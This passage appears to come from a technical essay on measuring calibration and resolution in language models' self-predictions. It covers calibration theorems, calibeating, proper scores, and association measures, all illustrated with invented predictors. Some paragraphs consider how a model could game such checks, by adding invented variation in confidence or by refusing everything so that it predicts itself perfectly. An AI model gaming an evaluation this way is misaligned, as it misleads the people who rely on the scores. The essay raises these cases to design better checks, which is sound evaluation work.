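The result holds however the outcomes arise. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a review of the subject, gives a short proof. A forecaster that knew Nature's strategy could compute the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest point on the grid. The observed frequencies would then almost certainly end up within a rounding error of the forecasts. The forecaster and Nature are playing a game in which one side's loss is the other's gain, so the minimax theorem guarantees the forecaster a randomized strategy that does just as well without knowing what Nature will do.

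Randomization is essential because without it a forecaster can be badly wrong every day, as happens if it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Oakes (1985) gives a version with random weather, in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it.

The minimax proof leaves the rule unspecified, but *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives one simple enough to run by hand. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into, say, ten intervals and forecasts only their midpoints (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%). If the observed frequency of rain after some forecast lies inside that forecast's interval, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster looks for two neighboring forecasts where it rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Such a pair always exists,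 because a frequency can't be too low for the bottom interval or too high for the top one.

The forecaster then chooses randomly between the two. Suppose it rained on 58 of the 100 days given 45%, and on 44 of the 100 days given 55%. The boundary between the intervals is 50%, so the rain frequency is 8 points too high for the lower forecast and 6 points too low for the higher one. Under Foster's rule, the forecaster states 45% with probability 6/14 and 55% with probability 8/14. Rain would worsen the record of the 45% forecast or improve that of the 55% forecast, while a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the expected effects cancel out whether or not it rains. The forecaster uses only its own record and no other information about the weather.

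According to Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the error of known randomized strategies for this kind of calibration shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ forecasts. They prove that this rate is the best possible in general. At this rate, a forecaster needs a hundred times as many forecasts to make the error ten times smaller.

A language model that gets no feedback between queries can't run Foster's rule, so the theorem doesn't explain how an actual model came to be calibrated. It does imply that a calibration record, however long, doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything about the cases. The record can still show that the numbers are safe to act on, which is all that defenders of this view need to claim.

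A constant prediction is safe in this way only while the mix of cases matches the one behind the record. One remedy is to require calibration within each subject. If the two groups of questions in the earlier example were two subjects, A could pass only by stating 90% for one and 40% for the other, as B does. Passing would then take resolution, but only between groups that the evaluator thought of. In their review, Foster and Vohra consider a sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever and a forecaster who always says 50%. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but the outcome after two zeros in a row is always 1.

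Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result. If a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also pass it with high probability, on any sequence of outcomes. No test of this kind, however well designed, can exclude every ignorant forecaster. But the ignorant forecaster may need vastly more computation than the test does. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that such a forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to cheat on a benchmark.

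### Calibration and resolution together

Requiring resolution as well excludes A. In 1982 the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg defined "better informed" without choosing a score. As Bröcker explains their idea, one forecast is "sufficient" for another if someone who has only the first can imitate the second, using random draws where necessary, so that the imitation has the same statistical relation to the outcomes as the original. If both forecasts are calibrated, the first is "at least as refined" as the second.

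B is more refined than A, since anyone who has B's forecasts can imitate A by saying 70% every time. Randomly discarding some forecasts can also destroy part of the information. Suppose someone discards a random half of B's 600 confident forecasts and groups those questions with the other 400. The result is a calibrated forecaster that says 90% on 300 questions and about 61% on 700, with a resolution of 0.017, down from 0.06. No set of payoffs could make this forecaster more valuable than B, because a user with B's forecasts could always produce the degraded ones and act on those instead.

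Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery made the same idea a goal for forecasters, who should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Requiring calibration means that forecasters can become sharper only by being better informed, not just by exaggerating. Bröcker regards their principle as a conjecture and answers it with a related result, that the recalibrated version of a forecast gets the best expected score of any forecast that can be derived from it.

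Foster, who helped prove the 1998 theorem, later drew a similar conclusion from it. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) argue that expertise calls for the Brier score and not for calibration alone. They describe a forecaster who uses knowledge of the weather to sort days into bins and labels each bin with the stated probability. Calibration measures whether the labels are right. The refinement score measures the variance of the outcomes inside the bins, which equals uncertainty minus resolution, so lower is better.

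The labels are also much easier to fix than the sorting, which is perhaps the best argument for insisting on resolution. Recalibrating in hindsight is simple, and Foster and Hart prove that something almost as simple works in advance. Each time the forecaster states $p$, replace it with the frequency of the event on all previous occasions when the forecaster stated $p$. They call this "calibeating", because the new forecasts beat the old ones by the old ones' calibration error. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score of the new forecasts exceeds the refinement score of the old ones by at most

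$$\frac{N}{t}\left(\ln\frac{t}{N}+1\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of cases and $N$ the number of different probabilities that the forecaster uses. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks.

D uses two probabilities, so the bound over 1,000 cases is 0.014. D's refinement score is 0.150, so calibeating would reduce its Brier score from 0.219 to 0.164 or less, without looking ahead or needing access to the model. If a model used all 101 whole percentages, the bound over 1,000 cases would be 0.33. This exceeds the maximum uncertainty term, so the guarantee would be useless. The method therefore needs either few confidence levels or a long record.

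The procedure doesn't use the original labels, and Foster and Hart point out that a forecast could even be "a nice day". An evaluator could therefore apply it to verbal confidence ("fairly sure") or to ratings from 1 to 5 without first deciding which probability each one stands for. The labels could also be pairs, such as a model's written confidence and its token probability, which sort the cases at least as well as either signal alone.

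Later papers also distinguish calibration from expertise. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) starts from the observation that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) says the new forecasts gain calibration without losing expertise.

But calibeating needs a record of past outcomes. If nobody has measured what a model does in some situation, nobody can correct its predictions there, so they have to be right as stated. Blandfort and Pawar want to use self-predictions in just such situations, where the calibration requirement is harder to drop than it seems from the mathematics.

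### Does demanding resolution reward invented variation?

A model's self-predictions may lack resolution because the outcomes can't be predicted any better than by their average rate. Foster and Hart note that if rain is an independent 50% chance every day, no forecaster can get a long-run Brier score below 0.25. A model's correctness on very similar questions could be unpredictable in the same way, and so could its refusals at a high temperature. The best self-prediction would then be the same probability every time. The worry is that failing models for lack of resolution would train them to vary their stated confidence just to pass the check.

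Reporting a probability that differs from the model's own estimate doesn't improve its expected result under a proper score, as the coin-tossing predictor in the earlier example showed. If the estimate is $p$ and the model reports $q$, its expected Brier score rises by $(q-p)^2$. Other strictly proper scores also penalize the difference.

The protection belongs to the total score, however, and not to resolution measured by itself. Divide $N$ cases at random into $K$ groups, and the groups will differ a little by chance. With a base rate of $\bar{y}$, the average resolution that results is

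$$\frac{K-1}{N-1}\,\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

With 100 cases, ten groups and a base rate of 70%, invented variation in the predictions produces a measured resolution of 0.019, almost a third of what B gets from real knowledge. If every prediction is different, each case forms its own group and measured resolution reaches its maximum. This doesn't improve the total Brier score, because the reliability term grows by the same amount. An evaluator who sets a minimum for resolution alone would therefore reward invented variation, especially on smaller test sets.

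A pass mark on a proper score can reintroduce the problem. Suppose a model answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and has to beat the base-rate predictor, but has no information about which answers are correct beyond the 70% rate. If it states 70% every time, it ties and fails. If it randomly adds or subtracts one percentage point on each question, its expected score gets worse by only 0.0001, but it has a little more than a one-in-three chance of beating the base-rate predictor by luck. Honest forecasts still give the best expected score, but the pass mark gives the model a reason to gamble. Requiring an improvement too large to be luck mostly removes that incentive.

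A model can also score well on predictions of its own behavior without having learned anything about itself, because it controls the outcome. If it refuses everything and predicts that it will, it gets a perfect Brier score of 0, but it has only become easier to predict. Pres and colleagues propose training models to be consistent with their own descriptions, and they add a second objective based on ground-truth data or rewards to rule out trivial solutions. An evaluation can similarly avoid rewarding such solutions by comparing the model with a predictor that always gives the base rate. That predictor also scores 0 when the model always refuses, so the model gains no advantage over it.

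An honest model that faces unpredictable events will show no resolution, so it will fail any check that demands some. This seems unavoidable given Sandroni's theorem, which applies to tests that nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A check that demands resolution falls outside the theorem only because it sometimes fails such a forecaster. A failed resolution check therefore shows that the model's confidence doesn't help anyone sort the cases, but it doesn't prove that the model misreported what it knew.

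In practice, more information is often available. Mbacke and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether a model's answer is correct, using existing uncertainty scores together with the model's record on similar questions. They report that the classifiers consistently outperformed those scores alone, and they argue that extra information of this kind can improve calibration. In principle, though, calibration doesn't need it, because Bröcker shows that any true conditional probability is calibrated, however little information it uses. Extra information improves the resolution.

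### One proper score against the base rate

If a proper score already penalizes poor calibration, poor resolution and invented variation, a confidence check could simply report the model's score next to the base-rate predictor's. A model beats the base rate only if its predictions carry information about the cases and miscalibration doesn't cancel the benefit. Computing the score requires no bins, so there is no need to agree on bin widths.

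A proper score also has a direct meaning for users. Let $c$ be the confidence above which a particular user acts on an answer. Charge the user $1-c$ for leaving a right answer unused and $c$ for using a wrong one, which makes $c$ the correct cutoff. Now average the charge over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. For an answer with stated confidence $p$ the average is

$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \quad\text{if it is right,}\qquad \int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2} \quad\text{if it is wrong}$$

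This is half the Brier penalty in both cases, so the Brier score measures the losses of a population of users whose cutoffs are spread evenly over the range.

The comparison with the base rate is necessary because proper scores, as Foster and Vohra write in their review, are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one forecaster against an unknown process. A Brier score of 0.21 might be the best anyone could achieve or it might be poor, and we can't tell which without knowing in advance how predictable the outcomes are. Anyone can construct a base-rate predictor for comparison. Beating it shows that the model's predictions contain information beyond the overall frequency, but not how much more they could have contained.

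A developer can't tell from a single number what to do next. D has a Brier score of 0.219, and so does a predictor that gives 79.4% for every answer. Recalibration would bring D down to 0.150, but it would bring the constant predictor down only to 0.210, the score for always predicting the base rate. A developer who sees only the original scores would treat the two models alike, although D needs a small correction table and the constant predictor needs a new source of information.

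Defenders of the single score can easily respond by reporting it twice, before and after recalibration. The first score measures how good the numbers are as stated, and the second measures how good they could become. But Siegert's derivation uses the same two scores to separate reliability from resolution, so reporting both in effect means assessing calibration and resolution separately again.

### The same answers under a payoff

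To see what each requirement protects, suppose a user gains 1 point by acting on a correct answer, loses 3 by acting on a wrong one, and gets 0 for not acting. Acting on an answer with confidence $p$ has an expected value of $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$, so the user should act only when confidence is above 75%.

A assigns 70% to every answer, so its user never acts and earns 0. B's user acts on the 600 answers at 90%, of which 540 are right, and earns 540 − 180 = 360. C overstates its confidence in both groups, but its 99% and 50% fall on the same sides of 75% as B's 90% and 40%, so its user also earns 360. D assigns 99% and 80%, both above 75%, so its user acts on all 1,000 answers and loses 200, the same as if D had given no confidence at all.

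The user of a calibrated model doesn't lose on average over the test cases, because the user acts only when the expected value is positive, and calibration makes the expected value equal to the average result. To earn more than the base rate alone would allow, the user also needs resolution, meaning groups of predictions that are right at different rates, and those rates must lie on both sides of the cutoff. If B's groups were right 74% and 60% of the time, its predictions would have some resolution, but its user would still earn nothing.

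Different stakes lead to a different result. The table adds a predictor E, which assigns 100% confidence to 200 questions and gets them all right, and assigns 62.5% to the other 800 and gets 500 of them right. E is calibrated, but its resolution is 0.0225, much lower than B's 0.06.

| Predictor | Payoff the user expects, error costs 3 | Actual payoff, error costs 3 | Actual payoff, error costs 5 | Actual payoff, error costs 19 |
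|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 360 | 360 | 240 | 0 |
| C | 576 | 360 | 240 | −600 |
| D | 656 | −200 | 240 | −600 |
| E | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A check that requires only calibration passes A, B and E. None of them ever loses money, but A never earns any, and the check rejects C, which is as good as B at two of the three stakes. A check that also requires resolution passes only B and E, the two that a cautious buyer would want. A check that compares Brier scores with the base rate passes B, C and E. This selection is the most profitable when an error costs 3, but when an error costs 19, C loses 600, because a user with a 95% cutoff trusts the answers C gives with 99% confidence, and one in ten of those is wrong.

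The Brier score averages over many kinds of users, so it can mislead any particular one. D has a worse Brier score than the base rate, but it earns 240 for a user who loses 5 per error, because that user's cutoff of 83% happens to exclude D's bad group. B has a better Brier score and more resolution than E, but it is worthless to the user with the highest stakes, who would do well with E. Neither B nor E is sufficient for the other in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense, so no ranking of the two holds for every use.

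### What the choice depends on

Knowing the intended use settles much of the disagreement. Somebody who knows the stakes and has a record of similar cases can calculate the payoff directly and has little need for a general requirement. A company that publishes a model for unknown users cannot do this. Some users will take the percentages literally and others will only use them to decide which answers to review first, so both calibration and resolution matter. If the purpose is to learn how a model would behave in situations that are hard to test, a constant prediction is useless however well calibrated it is, and a miscalibrated prediction is hard to correct.

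The choice between these views also depends on how often real models behave like Predictor A, which is a thought experiment. If real models' confidence always rose and fell with their accuracy, a calibration check would rarely pass an uninformative model, and requiring only calibration would be a reasonable shortcut. The shortcut is riskier if models tend to give confidences close to the base rate, and riskier still if developers select or train them on ECE, because giving the base rate improves ECE. Models may also do this more often when predicting their behavior than when stating confidence in their answers, so evidence about one doesn't settle the question for the other.

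Requiring resolution also depends on being able to measure it well enough. In a small test, chance alone produces some resolution, and the amount depends on how many groups the evaluator sorts the predictions into. A total score avoids the grouping, which is an advantage when there are only a hundred cases. Many self-predictions don't include a probability. If a model predicts only a category, such as "partial refusal" or "answer B", the evaluator can't plot it on a reliability diagram or subtract it from an outcome.

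## Measuring resolution when the prediction is a category

Suppose a model predicts whether it will comply with a request, refuse it or ask a clarifying question. Its self-prediction has two parts, a category and a confidence in that category, as in "refuse, 60%". Either part can be informative when the other isn't. The model may vary the category with the request but always state the same confidence, or it may always predict the same category but state higher confidence when that category is more likely to be correct. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, and whether the predicted category, or the full distribution if the model states one, tracks what the model does.

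### Three predictors on the same 100 scenarios

In an invented test of 100 scenarios, a model complies in 42, refuses in 34 and asks in 24. For each of three predictors, the table shows what the model does after each prediction.

| Prediction | Cases | Complied | Refused | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: "comply, 42%" | 100 | 42 | 34 | 24 |
| Q: "comply, 60%" | 50 | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| Q: "refuse, 60%" | 30 | 8 | 18 | 4 |
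| Q: "ask, 60%" | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| R: "comply, 60%" | 25 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| R: "comply, 36%" | 75 | 27 | 26 | 22 |

P is a base-rate predictor and gets 42 of the 100 cases right. Q's confidence is always 60%, but the category it predicts is informative, and it gets 60 right. R always predicts "comply", so it also gets 42 right, but its confidence helps distinguish its right predictions from its wrong ones. All three have perfectly calibrated confidence: 42% of P's predictions are right, 60% of Q's are right whichever category it predicts, and R is right in 15 of the 25 cases where its confidence is 60% and 27 of the 75 where it is 36%.

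### Three kinds of calibration

Write $c(x)$ for the category that the model predicts in scenario $x$, $h(x)$ for its confidence and $Y$ for what it does. Top-label calibration means

$$P\bigl(Y = c(x) \mid c(x), h(x)\bigr) = h(x)$$

Top-label calibration requires that a model refuse 60% of the time after predicting "refuse, 60%" and ask 60% of the time after predicting "ask, 60%". *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) proposed this condition to fix the usual one, which pools all the 60% predictions regardless of category. The paper gives the example of a system that tells half its patients they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, always with 60% confidence. The system is correct for 20% of the patients it tells they have disease 1 and for all of those it tells they have disease 2. The pooled accuracy is 60%, so the usual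 ECE is zero, but the top-label ECE is 0.4 because the stated confidence is off by 40 percentage points for both groups.

Gupta and Ramdas found a similar pattern in a real image classifier. Among its predictions with confidence between 50% and 60%, average accuracy matched average confidence almost exactly. Yet the classifier was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% of the time when it predicted another. Across four network designs, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the pooled ECE. Some papers, including *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), call the pooled version "top-label" as well.

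Class-wise calibration applies to models that state a probability $h_c(x)$ for every category $c$, including those they consider unlikely. It requires

$$P\bigl(Y = c \mid h_c(x)\bigr) = h_c(x) \quad \text{for every } c$$

Q states only one probability, so suppose it splits the remaining 40% equally between the other two categories. Q then gives "comply" a 20% chance in the 50 scenarios where it predicts refusing or asking. The model complies in 12 of those, or 24%, so Q is not class-wise calibrated, although its top-label ECE is still zero.

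Class-wise calibration doesn't guarantee top-label calibration either. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, explains that the class-wise condition groups all cases in which a category received 40%, whether the other two got 30% each or one of them got 60%. The 40% category is the model's prediction only with the 30–30 split. Errors in the cases where it is the prediction can cancel out errors in the cases where it isn't.

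Full-distribution calibration, which the literature calls "canonical", is the strictest condition. It looks at cases in which the model stated the same complete distribution and requires every category to occur as often as stated:

$$P\bigl(Y = c \mid h_1(x), \dots, h_M(x)\bigr) = h_c(x) \quad \text{for every } c$$

Q would meet this condition by stating 60%, 24% and 16% whenever it predicts "comply", and the corresponding observed frequencies for its other two predictions. The condition implies the other two conditions, but a model can meet both of those and still fail this one. Suppose a model always gives its favorite category 50%, the runner-up 30% and the last category 20%, and uses all six possible orders equally often. When the order is comply-refuse-ask, refuse-ask-comply or ask-comply-refuse, the runner-up occurs 40% of the time and the last category 10%. In the other three orders,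 the runner-up occurs 20% of the time and the last category 30%. The stated probabilities are then right on average for each category, even though every complete distribution the model states is wrong.

Checking this is expensive. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to tell a fully calibrated predictor from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of categories, and Gupta and Ramdas consider the check infeasible for as few as four or five. A model that states probabilities in steps of 10% can choose among 66 distributions over three categories and 3,003 over six, far too many for a test of a few hundred cases. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) adds that practical uses may not need so strict a condition. (A predictor like Q, which only ever makes three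 different statements, is easy to check.)

The base-rate predictor passes even the strictest calibration condition. If P assigns 42% to comply, 34% to refuse and 24% to ask in every scenario, all 100 cases form one group, and the frequencies in that group match the prediction exactly. P therefore has full-distribution calibration, which implies the other two kinds. Using a stricter definition of calibration reveals errors that a looser one misses, but it still doesn't test resolution.

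### AUROC on hits

The evaluator can check whether confidence separates hits from misses by computing AUROC on the stated confidence, with hits as the positive cases. P and Q each have only one confidence level, so all their cases tie and both get 0.5, while R gets 0.59.

This is the right measure for deciding which predictions to double-check. But it ranks R above Q, even though Q's predictions are right in 18 more of the 100 scenarios, because it uses only whether each prediction was right and doesn't compare the hit rate with anything.

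AUROC on hits can even reward worse predictions. Suppose Q replaced its 20 "ask" predictions with "comply, 20%". The model complied in 4 of those 20 scenarios, so the new predictions are calibrated. Q's hits would fall from 60 to 52, but its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.63, because Q would now give lower confidence to predictions that are more often wrong. AUROC on hits should therefore be reported with the hit rate.

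A high AUROC may also come from the category alone. A model that gives 90% confidence to every "comply" prediction and 50% to every "refuse" prediction will get an AUROC above 0.5 if its "comply" predictions are right more often. Anyone who knew how often the model was right in each category could have assigned the same percentages. Computing AUROC separately for each predicted category shows whether the confidence adds information beyond the category.

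### Resolution with several categories

Murphy's resolution extends to any number of categories by summing over them. In the notation used for yes-or-no outcomes, with $f_{kc}$ for the frequency of category $c$ in group $k$ and $\bar{y}_c$ for its base rate, Merkle and Hartman give

$$\text{RES} = \sum_k w_k \sum_c (f_{kc}-\bar{y}_c)^2, \qquad \text{UNC} = \sum_c \bar{y}_c(1-\bar{y}_c)$$

For the 100 scenarios, uncertainty is

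$$1 - (0.42^2 + 0.34^2 + 0.24^2) = 0.650$$

which is close to the maximum of 2/3 for three categories. P has one group, so its resolution is zero. Q's groups have these squared distances from the base rates:

- "comply": $(0.60-0.42)^2 + (0.24-0.34)^2 + (0.16-0.24)^2 = 0.049$
- "refuse": $(0.27-0.42)^2 + (0.60-0.34)^2 + (0.13-0.24)^2 = 0.102$ (computed from unrounded frequencies)
- "ask": $(0.20-0.42)^2 + (0.20-0.34)^2 + (0.60-0.24)^2 = 0.198$

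Weighting them by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives a resolution of 0.095. The "ask" group is the smallest but contributes the most, because asking is common in that group and rare overall. With two categories, these formulas count every deviation twice, so both terms are double their yes-or-no values and only their ratio can be compared with the yes-or-no case.

For Q that ratio is 0.095/0.650, or 0.146. Statisticians have known it since 1954 as Goodman and Kruskal's tau. Huang, Shi and Wang (2011), in *Nominal Association Vector and Matrix*, derive it from a general recipe,

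$$\frac{V(Y)-V(Y \mid X)}{V(Y)}$$

where $V(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the outcome and $V(Y \mid X)$ what remains of it once the prediction $X$ is known. Using $\sum_c \bar{y}_c(1-\bar{y}_c)$ for $V$ produces tau. There is a simple way to read the number. Somebody who guesses the model's behavior at random, in proportion to the base rates, is wrong 65.0% of the time. If they know Q's prediction and guess in proportion to the frequencies in its group, they are wrong 55.6% of the time, which is 14.6% fewer errors. When prediction and outcome both have only two values, according to *An association measure for mixed-type variables* (2026), the same ratio equals the familiar $R^2$ of a linear regression.

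Huang and colleagues prove that tau is zero only if prediction and outcome are statistically independent, so unlike several other measures, it detects any association. However, the evaluator has to group predictions by the whole statement, including both category and probability. R's resolution is 0.019 when "comply, 60%" and "comply, 36%" count as different predictions, but zero when the evaluator groups by category alone.

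The ratio can also differ widely between categories, which a single overall figure doesn't show. Huang and colleagues compute it separately for each category. In a data set with 23,370 observations and six outcome categories, they found an overall tau of 0.076, with values from 0.024 to 0.244 for individual categories. For Q the values are fairly even, at 0.135 for complying, 0.130 for refusing and 0.178 for asking. If the test is meant to anticipate refusals, the refusal figure matters more than the overall one.

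Like resolution for yes-or-no outcomes, tau doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. Suppose Q predicted "refuse" wherever it now predicts "comply", "ask" wherever it now predicts "refuse", and "comply" wherever it now predicts "ask". Its groups and resolution would stay the same, but its hits would fall from 60 to 20.

### The uncertainty coefficient

The same recipe with Shannon entropy in place of $V$ gives the uncertainty coefficient, also known as Theil's U. It is the log-score version of resolution divided by uncertainty. The entropy of the 100 outcomes is 1.074 nats. Within Q's groups it averages 0.939, so

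$$U = \frac{1.074-0.939}{1.074} = 0.125$$

Like tau, this coefficient detects any kind of dependence and is unaffected by how the categories are named. The two usually give similar results. They differ most when a prediction nearly rules an outcome in or out, because entropy gives more weight than squared differences to a change from 5% to 1%. That makes $U$ attractive for rare behavior. Its drawback is that a share of nats has no obvious meaning for a user, who can't tell from a $U$ of 0.125 how many more predictions will be right.

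### Lambda

Goodman and Kruskal's other measure from 1954, lambda, does answer that question. It compares two people who try to guess the model's behavior. One knows only the base rates and always guesses the most common category, while the other also knows the prediction and guesses the most common category in its group. Lambda is the share of the first person's errors that the second avoids. With $m$ for the mode baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common category,

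$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_k w_k \max_c f_{kc} - m}{1-m}$$

For Q this is (0.60 − 0.42)/0.58 = 0.31.

Lambda can be zero even when the prediction carries a lot of information. *Association measures for two-way contingency tables* (Urasaki, Tahata and Tomizawa, 2025) explains that this happens when the same category is most common in every group, and that it tends to happen when one category dominates overall. R is a mild case. Its lambda is zero because "comply" is the most common outcome at both of its confidence levels.

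The problem is serious when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, and a predictor W gives only a category for each request. W predicts "refuse" for 100 requests, of which the model refuses 40, and "comply" for the other 900, of which it refuses 10. A refusal is 36 times as likely when W predicts "refuse" as when it predicts "comply", and W's resolution is 29% of the uncertainty. But the model complies with most requests in both groups, so the best guess is "comply" whatever W predicts, and lambda is zero.

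That zero is correct for someone who only wants to guess right as often as possible. It is misleading when missing a refusal is worse than a false alarm, because W's warnings are then worth acting on even though most of them are false.

Urasaki and colleagues discuss two repairs. Kvålseth's version replaces the average of the groups' highest frequencies with their root mean square, which gives W 0.14. It still depends only on the most common category in each group. Suppose a model makes two predictions equally often and complies 50% of the time after either one. After the first it refuses 40% of the time and asks 10%, and after the second it refuses 10% and asks 40%. Kvålseth's version is zero here too. Urasaki and colleagues propose letting both people name the two most likely categories, or more, and counting a success if the outcome is among them. With two categories, the person without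 the prediction succeeds 75% of the time here and the person with it 90%, so the two-category lambda is 0.6.

### Cohen's kappa

Tau, $U$ and lambda all let the user reinterpret the predictions. Cohen's kappa takes them at their word. It compares the hit rate $h$ with the agreement $e$ that would result by chance if the predictor handed out the same predictions at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{h-e}{1-e}, \qquad e = \sum_c v_c\,\bar{y}_c$$

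where $v_c$ is the share of cases in which the predictor names category $c$. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for other measures of association* gives the usual reading: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Q's chance agreement is

$$0.5 \times 0.42 + 0.3 \times 0.34 + 0.2 \times 0.24 = 0.36$$

so its kappa is 0.24/0.64 = 0.375. With its names rotated as above, Q's kappa drops to −0.19.

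Any predictor that predicts the same category every time gets a kappa of zero, since its hit rate equals its chance agreement. Zero is the right score for P, which is uninformative, but a predictor that always predicts "ask" and is right only 24 times also gets zero. So does R, because kappa doesn't take confidence into account.

Kappa also depends on how often the predictor names each category. A predictor that says "comply" 80 times, "refuse" 12 times and "ask" 8 times could get 60 hits, but its kappa would be 0.34 instead of Q's 0.375, because naming the most common category more often raises the agreement expected by chance. Q can't reach a kappa of 1 while it says "comply" 50 times and the model complies only 42 times. With those totals, it could get at most 92 hits and a kappa of 0.875.

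*Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* (2025) criticizes traditional association measures for this kind of shortfall and proposes one that can reach 1 whatever the totals. In its example of religion and country in Germany, Poland and Czechia, Muslims and Jews live almost entirely in Germany. A traditional measure gives a weak association for these data, while the new one gives a value close to 1. For self-predictions, however, the shortfall seems right, because a model that predicts it will comply 50 times but complies 42 times has made an error that a measure of agreement should reflect.

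### Skill over the mode baseline

Replacing the chance agreement with the mode baseline gives a stricter test:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{h-m}{1-m}$$

Q's skill is 0.31, P's is zero, and always predicting "ask" gets −0.31. Positive skill requires more hits than always predicting the most common category would get, so a constant predictor can't have positive skill.

Kappa is never lower than this skill, because chance agreement is an average of the base rates and can't exceed the largest of them. The gap can be large. W predicts 930 of 1,000 requests correctly, while always guessing "comply" would get 950 right. W's skill is therefore −0.40, but its kappa is 0.50. A paper could truthfully describe the same predictions as either "moderate agreement" or "worse than always guessing comply".

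Q's skill equals its lambda because each of its predictions names the most common outcome in its group. In general, let $h^*$ be the hit rate after renaming each prediction as the most common outcome that followed it. Then

$$\text{skill} = \lambda - \frac{h^*-h}{1-m}$$

The subtracted term measures the skill lost to wrong names and corresponds to the reliability term in Murphy's identity. Skill may be low because the predictions contain little information, or because they contain plenty but use the wrong names. For Q with rotated names, lambda is still 0.31, but subtracting 0.69 for wrong names gives a skill of −0.38.

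Skill computed from the Brier score also mixes calibration with resolution. If Q assigned 100% confidence to each of its categories, every miss would score 2 and its multi-category Brier score would be 0.80, worse than the 0.650 that P gets for stating the base rates. Q's Brier skill would be −0.23, even though its resolution would be unchanged. So an evaluator who treats a bare category as a 100% prediction will find negative skill in a predictor that beats the mode baseline by 18 hits.

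Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, use a simpler version for a benchmark of questions that models answer about themselves. They subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which gives the most common answer or the average rate, and don't divide by anything. They subtract it because a model whose answer changes under only 5% of prompt edits can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Without the division, even a perfect self-predictor gets a skill of 0.05 on such a task, compared with 0.5 on a task where half the answers change. Averages over tasks then depend partly on how high the dummy predictor scores on each task.

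Zeng and colleagues interpret positive skill as evidence that a model has information about individual examples. This inference is sound for a large enough sample, but a model can have such information without having positive skill. When the answer is a rate, they score a prediction as 1 minus its squared error. Suppose a behavior's true rate is 20% on half the prompts and 40% on the rest, and a model predicts 50% and 70%. The model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt perfectly, but it scores 0.91 and the dummy scores 0.99. Its skill is therefore −0.08, which is a resolution of 0.01 minus a reliability term of 0.09.

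### The measures side by side

| Measure | P | Q | Q, names rotated | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| AUROC on hits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | – |
| Resolution / uncertainty (tau) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty coefficient | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Lambda | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.375 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.50 |
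| Skill over the mode baseline | 0 | 0.31 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.40 |

P's predictions contain no information by any of the measures, but the measures give conflicting results for all the other predictors. For self-predictions, tau and the skill over the mode baseline work well together. Tau detects any information that a user could extract from the predictions, and the skill shows whether the categories are useful as stated. AUROC on hits is worth adding whenever the model states a confidence. Kappa is harder to justify as the main figure, because a predictor can have a respectable kappa and still do worse than a constant guess.

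### The ceiling on resolution

A tau as low as 0.15 may be the best that any predictor could achieve if the model's behavior varies between runs on the same prompt.

Let $\pi_c(x)$ be the probability that the model behaves in category $c$ when it runs on prompt $x$. The self-prediction can depend on the prompt but not on the random draws of the run that follows. The frequency of $c$ among cases with the same prediction is therefore, apart from sampling error, the average of $\pi_c(x)$ over those cases. By the law of total variance,

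$$\operatorname{Var}(\pi_c) = \operatorname{Var}(f_c) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\pi_c \mid \text{prediction})\bigr]$$

where $f_c$ is the frequency of $c$ in a case's group. Resolution is the sum of $\operatorname{Var}(f_c)$ over the categories, so

$$\text{RES} = \sum_c \operatorname{Var}(\pi_c) - \sum_c \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\pi_c \mid \text{prediction})\bigr] \;\le\; \sum_c \operatorname{Var}(\pi_c)$$

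The maximum attainable resolution is the variance of the true probabilities across prompts. A predictor reaches it if it gives different predictions for prompts with different true probabilities, for instance by stating the true probabilities. Bröcker showed that a less informed forecast can't have more resolution. This result extends the maximum to every strictly proper score, with that score's divergence in place of the variance.

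The rest of the uncertainty is randomness within prompts:

$$\text{UNC} = \sum_c \operatorname{Var}(\pi_c) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_c \pi_c(1-\pi_c)\Bigr]$$

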